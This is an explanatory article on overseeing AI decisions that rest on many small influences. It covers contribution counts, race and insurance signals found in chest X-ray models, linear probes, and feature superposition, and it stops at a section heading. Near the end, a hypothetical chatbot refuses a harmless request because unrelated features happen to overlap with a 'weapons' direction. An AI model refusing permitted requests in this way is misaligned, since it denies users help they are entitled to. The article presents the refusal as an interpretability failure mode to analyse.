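# Overseeing AI decisions that have no short, faithful explanation

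## What it means for a decision to have too many reasons to state

Machine learning models now make or inform decisions about loans, diagnoses and job applications. Regulators, doctors, auditors and developers oversee these models partly by reading explanations, which state what in the input or inside the model produced a given output. This works well when only a few things produced the output. But some models combine thousands of small influences, and an explanation short enough for a person to read leaves out most of them. Researchers in computer science, statistics and law have studied how such decisions arise, whether developers can avoid them, and what oversight is still possible when they can't.

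A bank refuses a loan because the applicant earns $28,000 and the bank's rule requires $30,000. A hospital's model scores ten thousand faint cues in each scan, each worth one point for or against disease, and flags any scan with a positive total. It flags one scan with 5,100 points for disease and 4,900 against. A sentence of ordinary length can give the whole reason for the refusal but not for the flag. In its commentary on the credit rules, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and adds that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Four of the scan's cues would account for at most four points of its 200-point margin.

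### Basic terms

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents or responds to, whether or not people have a word for it. Income is a feature, and so is a faint texture in one corner of a scan.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, so that predictions made from it hold when the input or the model changes. "Income below $30,000" is faithful because the bank's rule approves the loan if the income rises to $31,000. Suppose a report names four cues as the reason the model flagged the scan. Reversing all four lowers the score from 200 to 192, and the model still flags the scan. The report is unfaithful, even though each of the four cues did raise the score.

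Many explanation methods produce an attribution, a score for each feature meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) gives the usual requirement that the scores r₁ to rₚ, plus a constant r₀, add up to the model's output. Many methods meet this requirement only approximately.

f(x) = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₚ

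A linear model multiplies each feature's value by a fixed weight and adds the results, so a feature's ideal score in such a model is proportional to its weight times its value.

A sufficient subset is a set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take. For the loan, income alone is sufficient. For the scan, the smallest sufficient subset has 5,001 cues, because if only 5,000 were fixed, the rest could all be unfavorable and bring the total to zero. A looser definition requires only that the decision stay the same with a stated probability. If the remaining cues vary like independent coin tosses, holding 200 favorable cues fixed preserves the flag about 98 percent of the time, though 200 cues are still more than a radiologist would read.

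AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model separates two groups. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Counting contributions

Simply counting the features with nonzero scores is a poor guide, since a trivial feature then counts as much as a decisive one. Political scientists faced the same difficulty with small parties. Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *"Effective" Number of Parties*, introduced a count that weights each party by its size, and their formula carries over to the contributions a₁ to aₙ behind a decision. The effective number of contributions is

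N = (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)² / (a₁² + … + aₙ²)

Suppose one feature contributes 0.9 and ten others contribute 0.01 each. The absolute values sum to 1, the squares sum to 0.811, and N is 1/0.811, or about 1.2. With ten thousand equal contributions of size c, N is (10,000c)² / (10,000c²), which is ten thousand. The scan has this value. A decision like it is diffuse, meaning that it is spread over many features, none of which matters much alone. According to Trinity College Dublin's guide to the electoral index, a value of 4.14 means that a party system is as fragmented as if it had 4.14 equal-sized parties, but the index should not be taken for the actual number of parties. Likewise, N should not be taken for the actual number of features, since eleven contributed to the decision with an N of 1.2.

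Because the formula ignores signs, it can inflate N. For example, if one contribution is 1, a thousand are 0.01 and a thousand are −0.01, the small ones cancel and the total is 1, but N is about 368. Removing all the small features would leave the total unchanged, but they are not irrelevant, because removing only the negative ones would raise the total from 1 to 11.

In real models, the choice of counting rule can change the count several hundredfold. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, examined 115 next-token predictions by a small language model and counted how many internal components it takes to reach 90 percent of the total contribution to a prediction. The median was 53 when the total was the signed sum of contributions and 23,971 when it was the sum of their absolute values, for the same predictions and attribution. Oskin regards the contributions that cancel out as the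 network's internal housekeeping and prefers the smaller count. Whether or not that is right, a claim that a decision rests on "thousands of features" means little unless its author states the counting rule.

### The count depends on the vocabulary

The scan's ten thousand cues also add up to a single number. If the cues are pixel values x₁ to x₁₀₀₀₀ with weights w₁ to w₁₀₀₀₀, the model computes

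s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

and flags the scan when s is positive. Geometrically, s measures how far the image lies along one direction in a space with one dimension per pixel. A program can compute s for every scan in the archive, compare it across scanners and age groups, and raise an alarm when it drifts. Counted in pixels, the decision has ten thousand contributions. In a vocabulary that includes s it has one, although no human word names s.

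A new term used to explain a model's decision is worth having if it also helps to predict other outputs, or what happens when someone alters the input. Without that requirement, anyone could call a classifier's output score "suspicion" and offer the word as an explanation of every decision, when it only restates the decision. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) set a similar standard in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people need new words for machine concepts, and that a good one is general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to be informative. They also acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

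*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. They trained only the numbers that represent the word, until including it in a request produced single-sentence replies. When they asked the model for synonyms, its list included "lack", which has no evident connection with brevity for a human reader. The researchers use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that have a causal role in the model's behavior but that people see as unrelated.

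A decision is irreducible if no description with only a few parts is accurate. The term has a definite meaning only once someone specifies the vocabulary the description can use and how much error is tolerable.

### Three claims that people confuse

The statement "this decision has no simple explanation" may be a claim about the task, the trained model, or the concepts humans currently have. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

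When applied to a task, "too many reasons to state" means that no simple rule does the task accurately. Suppose a scan has ten thousand cues, each of which points toward disease in 51 percent of diseased patients and 49 percent of healthy ones, and that the cues vary independently within each group. One cue alone has an AUC of 0.51, where guessing would score 0.5. Four cues together reach only 0.52, a hundred about 0.61, a thousand about 0.81, and all ten thousand 0.998. Better training would not improve the four-cue rule, because each cue carries so little information. It is hard to show that a real task is like this, since failing to find a short rule does not prove that none exists. For some kinds of model, though, there are proofs about how short an explanation can be.

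Saying that a decision has too many reasons to state can mean that the trained model is complicated although a simple one would do. Suppose a model gives equal weight to ten thousand cues that are near-copies, all tracking the overall brightness of the image. Its N is still ten thousand, but one cue would work almost as well as all of them. Developers can test whether a simpler model would do by training a different one.

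*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between a standard language model and one that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on inputs altered to cause errors. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations (its internal values) as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. On a test of identifying the indirect object of a sentence, the standard model needed 343 features to reach 90 percent of the total attribution, and the adversarially trained model needed 276. On a test of comparing numbers, the counts were 90 and 63, but the adversarially trained model also showed the behavior more weakly, which could account for some of the difference. Both comparisons use absolute values, so the problem with signs remains.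 These results suggest that some of the complexity came from the model rather than the task, but 276 features is still too many for a short explanation.

If the claim that a decision has too many reasons to state is about human concepts, it means that the description is long only because nobody has found the right concepts. Hewitt and colleagues ask the reader to imagine having no word for "house" and describing one at every mention. Their best example comes from chess, where Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts new to human players from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This is good evidence that people can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts. It gives no estimate of how many, because the researchers looked for concepts they could teach, and their pupils had all won world titles. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between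 human and machine concepts to widen as systems surpass human performance. Superposition, in which a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions, also makes the concepts harder to find.

### Many small effects and interactions

The scan's cues are additive, meaning that each moves the score by the same amount whatever the others do. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they resist comprehension. They name four relevant mathematical properties: whether the model is linear, whether the output always moves in one direction as an input rises, whether it changes without sudden jumps, and how many variables there are. The scan's score has the first three properties, but it has too many variables for a reader to follow. Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model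 Interpretability*, makes the same point against the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. With enough features, nobody can work through a linear model's calculation in a reasonable time, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow.

Features that interact pose a different problem, because none has a fixed effect of its own. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and one model outputs their average while another outputs their product. When both features are +1, both models output 1, and an attribution that divides the credit equally gives each feature 0.5 in either model. N is 2 in both cases. Reversing one feature changes the average to 0 and the product to −1. Reversing both changes the average to −1 but leaves the product at 1. The two models have identical attributions but behave differently, so no one could predict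 the effect of a change from the scores alone.

Statisticians measure interaction with functional ANOVA, which assumes independent features and divides the variance of a model's output among single features, pairs, triples and larger groups. The mean dimension is the average size of these groups, weighted by their share of the variance. It is 1 for an additive model and 2 for the product above. For a model that outputs x₁ + x₁x₂, half the variance comes from x₁ alone and half from the pair, so the mean dimension is 1.5.

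Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, estimated this quantity for networks trained to sort small color photographs into ten classes. They obtained 2.97 for LeNet-5, an early and fairly simple design, 5.55 for DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101. These figures are low compared with the 3,072 numbers that make up each image, but they do not imply a short explanation, because 3,072 inputs form about 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples. The networks with more interaction were also more accurate, with test errors of about 30 percent for LeNet-5, 22 percent for DenseNet-121 and 19 percent for ResNet-101. Because neighboring pixels are correlated, Hahn and colleagues measured interactions among uncorrelated combinations of pixels, and a different set of coordinates could give different values.

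### What overseers want reasons for

Knowing the reasons for a model's decisions can help people predict its failures. Lipton recounts a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Presumably those patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model for triage might then have given them less care, which would have made the prediction wrong. People could spot this danger from a single legible association. In a diffuse model, the same mistake could be spread across thousands of small weights, none of which looks odd.

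Overseers also check whether decisions rest on forbidden grounds. A hiring decision may be unlawful if it rests on race, directly or indirectly. An auditor can check for this without a full account of the decision. But a list of the largest contributions to the decision may not be enough, because many features that seem unrelated to race can together act as a proxy for it. For example, models can predict both race and insurance status from chest X-rays.

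People subject to a decision want reasons so that they can contest it. The loan applicant can show that the bank recorded the wrong income, or can earn more and apply again. The patient with the flagged scan has no comparable fact to dispute, because removing the flag would require reversing a hundred cues.

Developers want to know a model's reasons so they can correct it. A common fault is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to detect. A developer can delete a shortcut that consists of one feature. Deleting a single pixel achieves almost nothing when the shortcut is spread over ten thousand, but a developer who has found its direction in pixel space can subtract that direction from every image, even if they cannot name the shortcut.

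Even a short and faithful explanation may not settle whether a decision was justified. Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones, whose rules are easy to state but don't make sense to people. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm's example of marketers who choose which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. People usually judge a rule by whether it makes sense to them, but machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that don't make sense to them. For such rules, Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document how they built the model, including the alternatives they considered and rejected.

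## Medical images: signals spread over the whole picture

Some shortcuts in medical images are easy to point to. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model trained to detect collapsed lungs may respond to the tube instead. It would then miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Technicians also place small metal letters in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of the letters can reveal the hospital. Because some hospitals see sicker patients than others, the hospital is a clue to whether the patient is sick. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes pneumonia and COVID-19 models that learned to recognize where an X-ray came from instead of signs of disease.

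A developer who suspects that a model relies on a tube or a letter in the image can cover it, see whether the output changes, and remove it from the training images. But a hospital's scanner and software also affect the brightness and texture of the whole image, and the developer can't cover those effects without covering the whole image.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. When asked to try, they do no better than chance, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* on removing identifying information from medical images. Neural networks do much better. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays in three collections: MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital; CheXpert, from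 Stanford; and a private one from Emory University in Atlanta. Together these held about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. The networks identified Asian, Black and White patients with AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from the other collections. Networks could also predict race, less accurately, from chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

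The researchers then tested whether simpler information could explain how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index, a measure of body size, had an AUC of only 0.55. Breast density had an AUC of 0.54, or 0.61 when combined with age, while a network given the mammograms reached 0.81. Disease labels reached at most 0.61. A model given age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65 on the Emory data, where the image networks were above 0.95. Because Black patients have denser bones on average, the researchers also clipped the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95, although they could not confirm that this removed all the bone.

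A network trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with an equal distribution of diseases fits this pattern less well, with an AUC of 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding many images, so the drop may have come from the smaller training set. Gichoya and colleagues accept that several of these factors together could explain part of the networks' ability. Their tests rule out each recorded variable as the main explanation, but a single number such as body-mass index captures little of how a body looks on an X-ray.

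The researchers next looked for the part of the image that carried the signal. An image can be split into broad areas of light and dark and fine detail such as edges and texture, and the networks could predict race from either. Blurring away the fine detail did little harm until it was severe. With the broad areas removed, the networks still did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Shrinking the image to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even with a 4 by 4 image the networks did better than guessing. Added noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80.

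The researchers could not trace the signal to one part of the image either. Networks could predict race from the lungs alone or from everything except the lungs, though less well than from the full image. When the researchers covered the areas that saliency maps (attributions drawn over the image) had marked as important, the AUC stayed at 0.67 or higher. They also divided each image into a 3 by 3 grid. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image.

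### Insurance in normal scans

Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, found a weaker signal for insurance type, which is not an anatomical trait but is a rough guide to income in the United States. They trained networks to distinguish patients with private insurance from those with public insurance (Medicare or Medicaid). To exclude obvious explanations, they used only frontal scans of patients under 65 with no abnormal findings or visible medical devices, which left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert.

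The best network, a DenseNet-121, had an AUC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. When the researchers assigned insurance labels at random, the AUC fell to about 0.5, so the networks were detecting a real signal in the images. Age, race and sex alone predicted insurance with an AUC of at most 0.59. Race does not seem to be the main source of that signal either, because a DenseNet-121 trained only on White patients in MIMIC-CXR still reached 0.695.

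These controls do not fully rule out ordinary explanations. The demographic model's improvement over guessing was almost half that of the best image network, and it received age in only three bands (under 40, 40 to 49, and 50 to 64). A network that estimates age more finely from the image could do better. The publicly insured patients may also have been less healthy. Americans under 65 mostly qualify for Medicare through long-term disability or kidney failure, and a scan with no abnormal finding can still show the effects of illness. Chen and colleagues suggest that stress, nutrition and access to care leave traces in bone, soft tissue and blood vessels. They also acknowledge that positioning, exposure or calibration might differ with insurance type. Their experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

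### What removing part of an image can show

Chen and colleagues also used a 3 by 3 grid. They trained MedMamba, a network designed for medical images, with one square of every scan blacked out, and then with all but one square blacked out. On full images its AUC was 0.668. With one square removed it was between 0.651 and 0.667, and with only one square kept it was between 0.592 and 0.638. They conclude that the insurance signal is spread across the image, with somewhat more of it in the upper two-thirds.

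A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose the network's scores for each group follow a bell curve, with the same spread in both groups, and let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUC of 0.668 corresponds to a d of about 0.62. If the nine squares carry independent cues of equal strength, their values of d² add up, so one square has a third of the full d and eight squares have 94 percent of it. If instead every square shows the same cue equally well, d is the same however many squares remain.

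| | Full image | One square removed | One square kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent cues | 0.668 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One cue repeated in every square | 0.668 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MedMamba, as measured | 0.668 | 0.651–0.667 | 0.592–0.638 |

Removing one square does little to show whether the model uses many separate cues or a single cue that appears everywhere, because the AUC should drop only slightly in either case. It would expose a shortcut confined to that square, such as a letter in the corner. The differences among the nine removals are also too small to rank the regions, since with 3,628 test images, chance alone can move an AUC of this size by about 0.02 in either direction.

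Keeping one square is more informative. The measured values fall between the two predictions, so the squares seem to share much of their information. In this simple model, the full image is only as informative as about 1.5 independent squares like the best one, or 3.5 like the worst. The race signal is repeated even more across squares. If a full-image AUC of 0.98 came from nine independent cues, one square would reach only about 0.75, but Gichoya and colleagues found that one square was usually almost as good as the whole image.

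A signal spread over the whole picture may therefore have one cause. If technicians used a slightly higher exposure for one group of patients, every pixel would change a little, but a person who knew about the setting could explain the prediction in one sentence. However, finding the signal in every square does not prove that the cause is simple, because every square might contain the same few hundred faint textures.

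Both teams also trained new networks on the altered images. This shows where information about race or insurance is available, but not which part of the image the original network used. Covering part of an image and running the original network on it would test that more directly, but the output may change just because the network wasn't trained on X-rays with black squares in them.

### The search for a single cause

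If a scanner setting explains the race signal, holding that setting constant should weaken the signal. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) first tested how well overall brightness predicts race. They reduced each image to the share of its pixels at each of 255 gray levels, which removes all shapes. The best AUC they reported using these shares was 0.77, for separating Black patients from everyone else.

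That figure may be a misprint. The paper pairs it with an accuracy of 68.5 percent, which is worse than the roughly 75 percent a program could get by labeling every image "not Black". A neural network given the same data had an accuracy of 77 percent and an AUC of 0.68, so the two values for the best model were probably swapped. The other AUCs from gray levels are mostly between 0.6 and 0.75. Brightness alone reveals something about race, but much less than the full image does. Some of this signal may come from body build, which affects how much of the picture is dark.

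Burns and colleagues then restricted the data to one make and model of scanner, one tube voltage and a narrow range of exposures. A network trained on the full images had an AUC of 0.99, the same as without these restrictions. This is good evidence that scanner model, voltage and exposure are not the main cause. The restrictions did not cover everything about how a technician takes an X-ray, such as the patient's position.

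View position does seem to affect how well AI recognizes race in chest x-rays. Lotter studied the effect of technical settings in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that view position is among the settings found to contribute strongly. In a standard view, the beam passes through the patient from back to front. Technicians often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand, and it enlarges the outline of the heart and changes how the lungs look, as *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* explains. If a hospital uses the two views at different rates for different racial groups, a network can learn about race from the view. This cue would be spread across many pixels, but it has a short name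 and hospitals often record it.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to reduce the race signal by changing the images. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, then froze it and trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal values. The race AUC was 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert, far below the values of Gichoya and colleagues, whose networks learned to predict race directly. Sutariya and Petersen also used only frontal views and randomly rotated and flipped the training images, which earlier work suggests reduces demographic shortcuts.

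Cropping each CheXpert image to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely changed the AUC for diagnosis (0.742 to 0.738). Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the race AUC further, to 0.57, but the diagnosis AUC fell to 0.70. On MIMIC-CXR, neither method made much difference to the race signal. The effect of cropping was therefore modest, although Sutariya and Petersen regard it as an effective way to reduce racial shortcuts.

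Nobody has yet reduced the race signal to one cause. View position accounts for some of it and gray levels carry some, but the scanner settings that Burns and colleagues tested account for little. The rest might come from hundreds of small anatomical and technical differences, or from a few that no one has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues cite two later studies that try to localize race features in X-rays, but knowing the location would not identify the cause, since a region can contain many cues, each of which can also affect other regions.

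### Detecting an attribute and using it

A network that can learn to predict race does not necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. In *Reading Race* (2021), an early version of their study, Gichoya and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race. Such a layer is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property. The probe had an AUC of 0.86, and they concluded that disease models are likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

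Glocker, Jones and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) that a probe can't show that a model uses race to predict disease. A DenseNet-121 turns each image into 1,024 internal values, and its last layer computes a disease score as a weighted sum of them. If the values are treated as coordinates in a space, race might correspond to one direction and the disease score to another. If the two directions are at right angles, moving an image along the race direction leaves the disease score unchanged, even though a probe could read race perfectly.

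They also ran the probe on networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. On CheXpert, a probe on a disease network had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for the three racial groups. A probe on a network trained only on everyday photographs did almost as well, at 0.77 to 0.79, and one on a network with random weights still reached 0.67 to 0.75. A successful probe therefore shows that race information from the image is still present after the network's processing. A model needs that information to use race, but it can retain the information without using it.

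A more direct test is to remove the information and measure how diagnosis changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using six networks and 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. They subtracted from the networks' internal values whatever a linear formula could predict from a given patient characteristic, then trained a new classifier for each of ten findings. Probes distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing race lowered the diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. For sex, the probe AUC was 0.94 and the diagnostic AUC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to detect, with a probe AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 characteristics.

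These small losses are evidence that the classifiers had little need for race, but weaker evidence that an ordinary classifier does not use it. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so it could learn to use other cues that carry similar information. Race is also a weak predictor of most findings, so a model could rely on it and gain almost no accuracy. The subtraction was only partial, since a nonlinear network could still detect race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91. When Kim and colleagues used a nonlinear removal method on five characteristics, heart failure and age still mattered most, and race and sex mattered least.

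Other evidence suggests that models do use demographic information. In a study described by MIT News (2024), the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest performance gaps between groups. The researchers suggest that these models use demographics as a shortcut. But a correlation across models could have other causes, and Kim and colleagues found no such link between a model's dependence on race and its racial performance gap. In their comparison, a network tied for the highest dependence on race had the smallest gap.

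### Where group differences arise

Whatever the mechanism, some models make different errors for different groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray models underdiagnosed female, younger, Black, Hispanic and Medicaid patients more often than others, meaning that the models falsely reported these patients as healthy. Part of such a difference can come from the test data. When Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets to balance race, age and disease frequency, most of the racial differences in the "no finding" label went away. Differences in detecting fluid around the lungs remained, and the CheXpert model was worse at detecting it in Black patients.

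In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences come from how a model ranks patients or from the threshold for raising an alarm. They built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine public image networks and 13 findings. Each model used a single threshold for all patients, set to catch 80 percent of positive cases in a validation set.

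The distinction matters because two groups can have the same AUC but very different error rates. Suppose a model gives every patient in one group, sick or healthy, a score 0.1 higher than it would give a similar patient in another group. This doesn't change how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones within each group. But more patients in the higher-scoring group cross the shared threshold, so that group gets more false alarms and fewer missed diagnoses.

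At each of the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the 117 models had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC. But false alarm rates differed significantly by race for 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. The median gap between the groups with the most and the fewest false alarms was 12 per 100 scans without the finding in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Among Boston patients under 40, the models raised a median of 28 false alarms per 100 healthy scans for White patients and 13 for Hispanic patients. They also caught 70 percent of true cases in White patients and 50 percent in Hispanic patients.

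Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before they retrain a model. They did not test new thresholds, but they note that Lotter reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. A hospital can set thresholds by view without knowing which pixels produced the difference or what race a patient is.

The same shift in scores could come from a model that uses race as a shortcut and adds a little to the score of everyone in a group, or from real differences in how severe the disease is or how doctors label it. The gap was about the same when the image network had random weights, so it does not depend on what the image networks had learned. The classifiers on top could still have used race, because Glocker and colleagues showed that random weights preserve some of the racial signal. Lotfinia and colleagues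 also did not prove that the rankings are equal. In Boston, the median racial difference in AUC was 0.060, but a difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant.

### What a radiologist can check

A radiologist who looks at the same X-ray as the model can catch many of its mistakes. If the model reports fluid around the lungs and there is none, the radiologist can overrule it. They can also distrust the result if they notice a chest tube, a letter in the corner or an unusual view.

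Radiologists can't see whether race or insurance affected the score. *Reading Race* gives the extreme example of a model that uses race to misclassify every Black patient. It argues that radiologists could not tell this from the images, and that they usually do not have the patient's race in front of them. They might notice that the model makes many errors, but they would not know what the affected patients had in common. A saliency map would help little, because a mark over the upper chest could reflect disease, body build, exposure or race.

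No one can see smaller differences in a single case, even if they know the patient's race. Suppose a model raises false alarms for 20 percent of healthy patients in one group and 26 percent in another, a gap as large as the median at Stanford. An auditor would need about 770 healthy patients from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. No radiologist could track that many cases from memory, but a hospital could compare the rates overnight if its database recorded the model's output, the confirmed diagnosis and the patient's race. Gichoya and colleagues recommend audits of this kind and ask that imaging datasets include self-reported race where possible. Only two of the six chest X-ray datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues used include it.

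## How networks pack many features into few neurons

A neural network processes an image or a sentence in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and the unit that produces each number is a neuron. If every neuron responded to one feature, an overseer could explain a decision by listing the most active neurons. Some neurons do, such as those that detect curves in images, but many others respond to several unrelated things, especially in language models. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition can make a single reason for a decision look spread across many neurons, and it can let unrelated features affect the decision.

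### Features as directions

A list of d activations is a point in a space with d dimensions. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in this space, like the direction s through pixel space in the scan example. A famous result about word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, supports this picture. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen", as if gender had its own direction. If feature j has strength fⱼ and a direction wⱼ of length 1, the activations are

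h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The next layer can read feature i by measuring how far h lies along wᵢ. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, divide such a reading into the feature's own strength and cross-talk from the others:

reading of i = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

The sum covers every other feature, and wᵢ · wⱼ is the overlap between two directions (the cosine of the angle between them). When the directions are at right angles, the overlap is zero and the reading is exact. But in d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to each other. With more than d features, some must overlap, and the error this causes in a reading is called interference.

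A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent two features at right angles to each other, each 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Each neuron would then respond to both features, but the features would not interfere with each other.

### Why rare features can share dimensions

Suppose a layer has one dimension but must represent two features, each of which is either off (0) or on (1). The layer can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so h = f₁ − f₂. The next layer reads the first feature from the positive part of h and the second from the negative part. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when both are off. If each is on for 5 percent of inputs, independently, both are on for 1 input in 400. If the layer stored only the first feature,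 it would be wrong whenever the second was on, which is 1 input in 20.

This works because the features are sparse, meaning they are zero on most inputs, and because the reading is nonlinear. A linear reading can explain at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

Researchers had speculated about superposition for years before Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it directly. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

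h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is a feature's direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b contains one constant per feature, which can cancel small positive errors. The researchers varied how often features were zero and how much each one mattered to the training score.

In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were almost always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

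Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. Non-neighboring directions are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. The table shows the readings when the active features have strength 1, before adding the constant and applying the ReLU.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
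| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Adding a constant of −0.31 and then applying a ReLU removes every false reading in the first two rows, although it also shrinks the correct reading in the first row to 0.69. In the third row, it removes the readings for both features that are present and leaves one for feature 2, which is absent. At this level of sparsity, exactly two non-neighboring features are active on only about 4 percent of inputs, so storing all five features helps the network more than such mistakes hurt it.

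### Interference in a large layer

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and random directions in such a space are nearly at right angles to each other. The squared overlaps between a direction of length 1 and the d axes of the space add up to 1. For a random direction no axis is special, so each squared overlap averages 1/d. In 1,000 dimensions the typical overlap is about 0.03, compared with 0.31 for neighbors in the pentagon. The number of directions a space can hold with overlaps below a small fixed limit grows exponentially with d.

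Now suppose k other features are active at strength 1. Each adds its overlap to the reading, and the overlaps are as likely to be negative as positive. Independent errors add by their squares, so the noise in the reading has a typical size of

√(k × 1/d) = √(k/d)

With 100 active features in 1,000 dimensions, this is √0.1, or about 0.32. With ten active features, it is 0.1. The formula does not include the total number of stored features, which is why a layer can store so many as long as few are active at once.

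The total number of features still affects the number of false readings. Suppose a layer stores 100,000 features and the next layer counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. With ten features active, false readings almost never occur. With 100 active, about 6 percent of the absent features exceed the threshold, which is more than 5,000 false readings. Trained networks can do better than random directions, for example by giving opposite directions to features that rarely occur together.

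Small overlaps can also add up to change a decision. Suppose a chatbot refuses any request whose reading along a "weapons" direction exceeds 0.5. A user asks about something harmless, and 100 features unrelated to weapons are active. Each overlaps slightly with the weapons direction, which raises or lowers the reading by 0.032. If 60 features raise it and 40 lower it, the reading is 0.64 and the chatbot refuses. If each feature were equally likely to raise or lower the reading, 60 or more would raise it about 3 percent of the time.

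The effective number of contributions to this refusal is 100. Removing any five of the 60 positive ones would change the decision, but removing fewer would not. People might be able to name each of the 100 features, such as the past tense or a mention of soup, but none is a reason to refuse. They contributed only because of where their directions happened to lie.

### From storing features to computing with them

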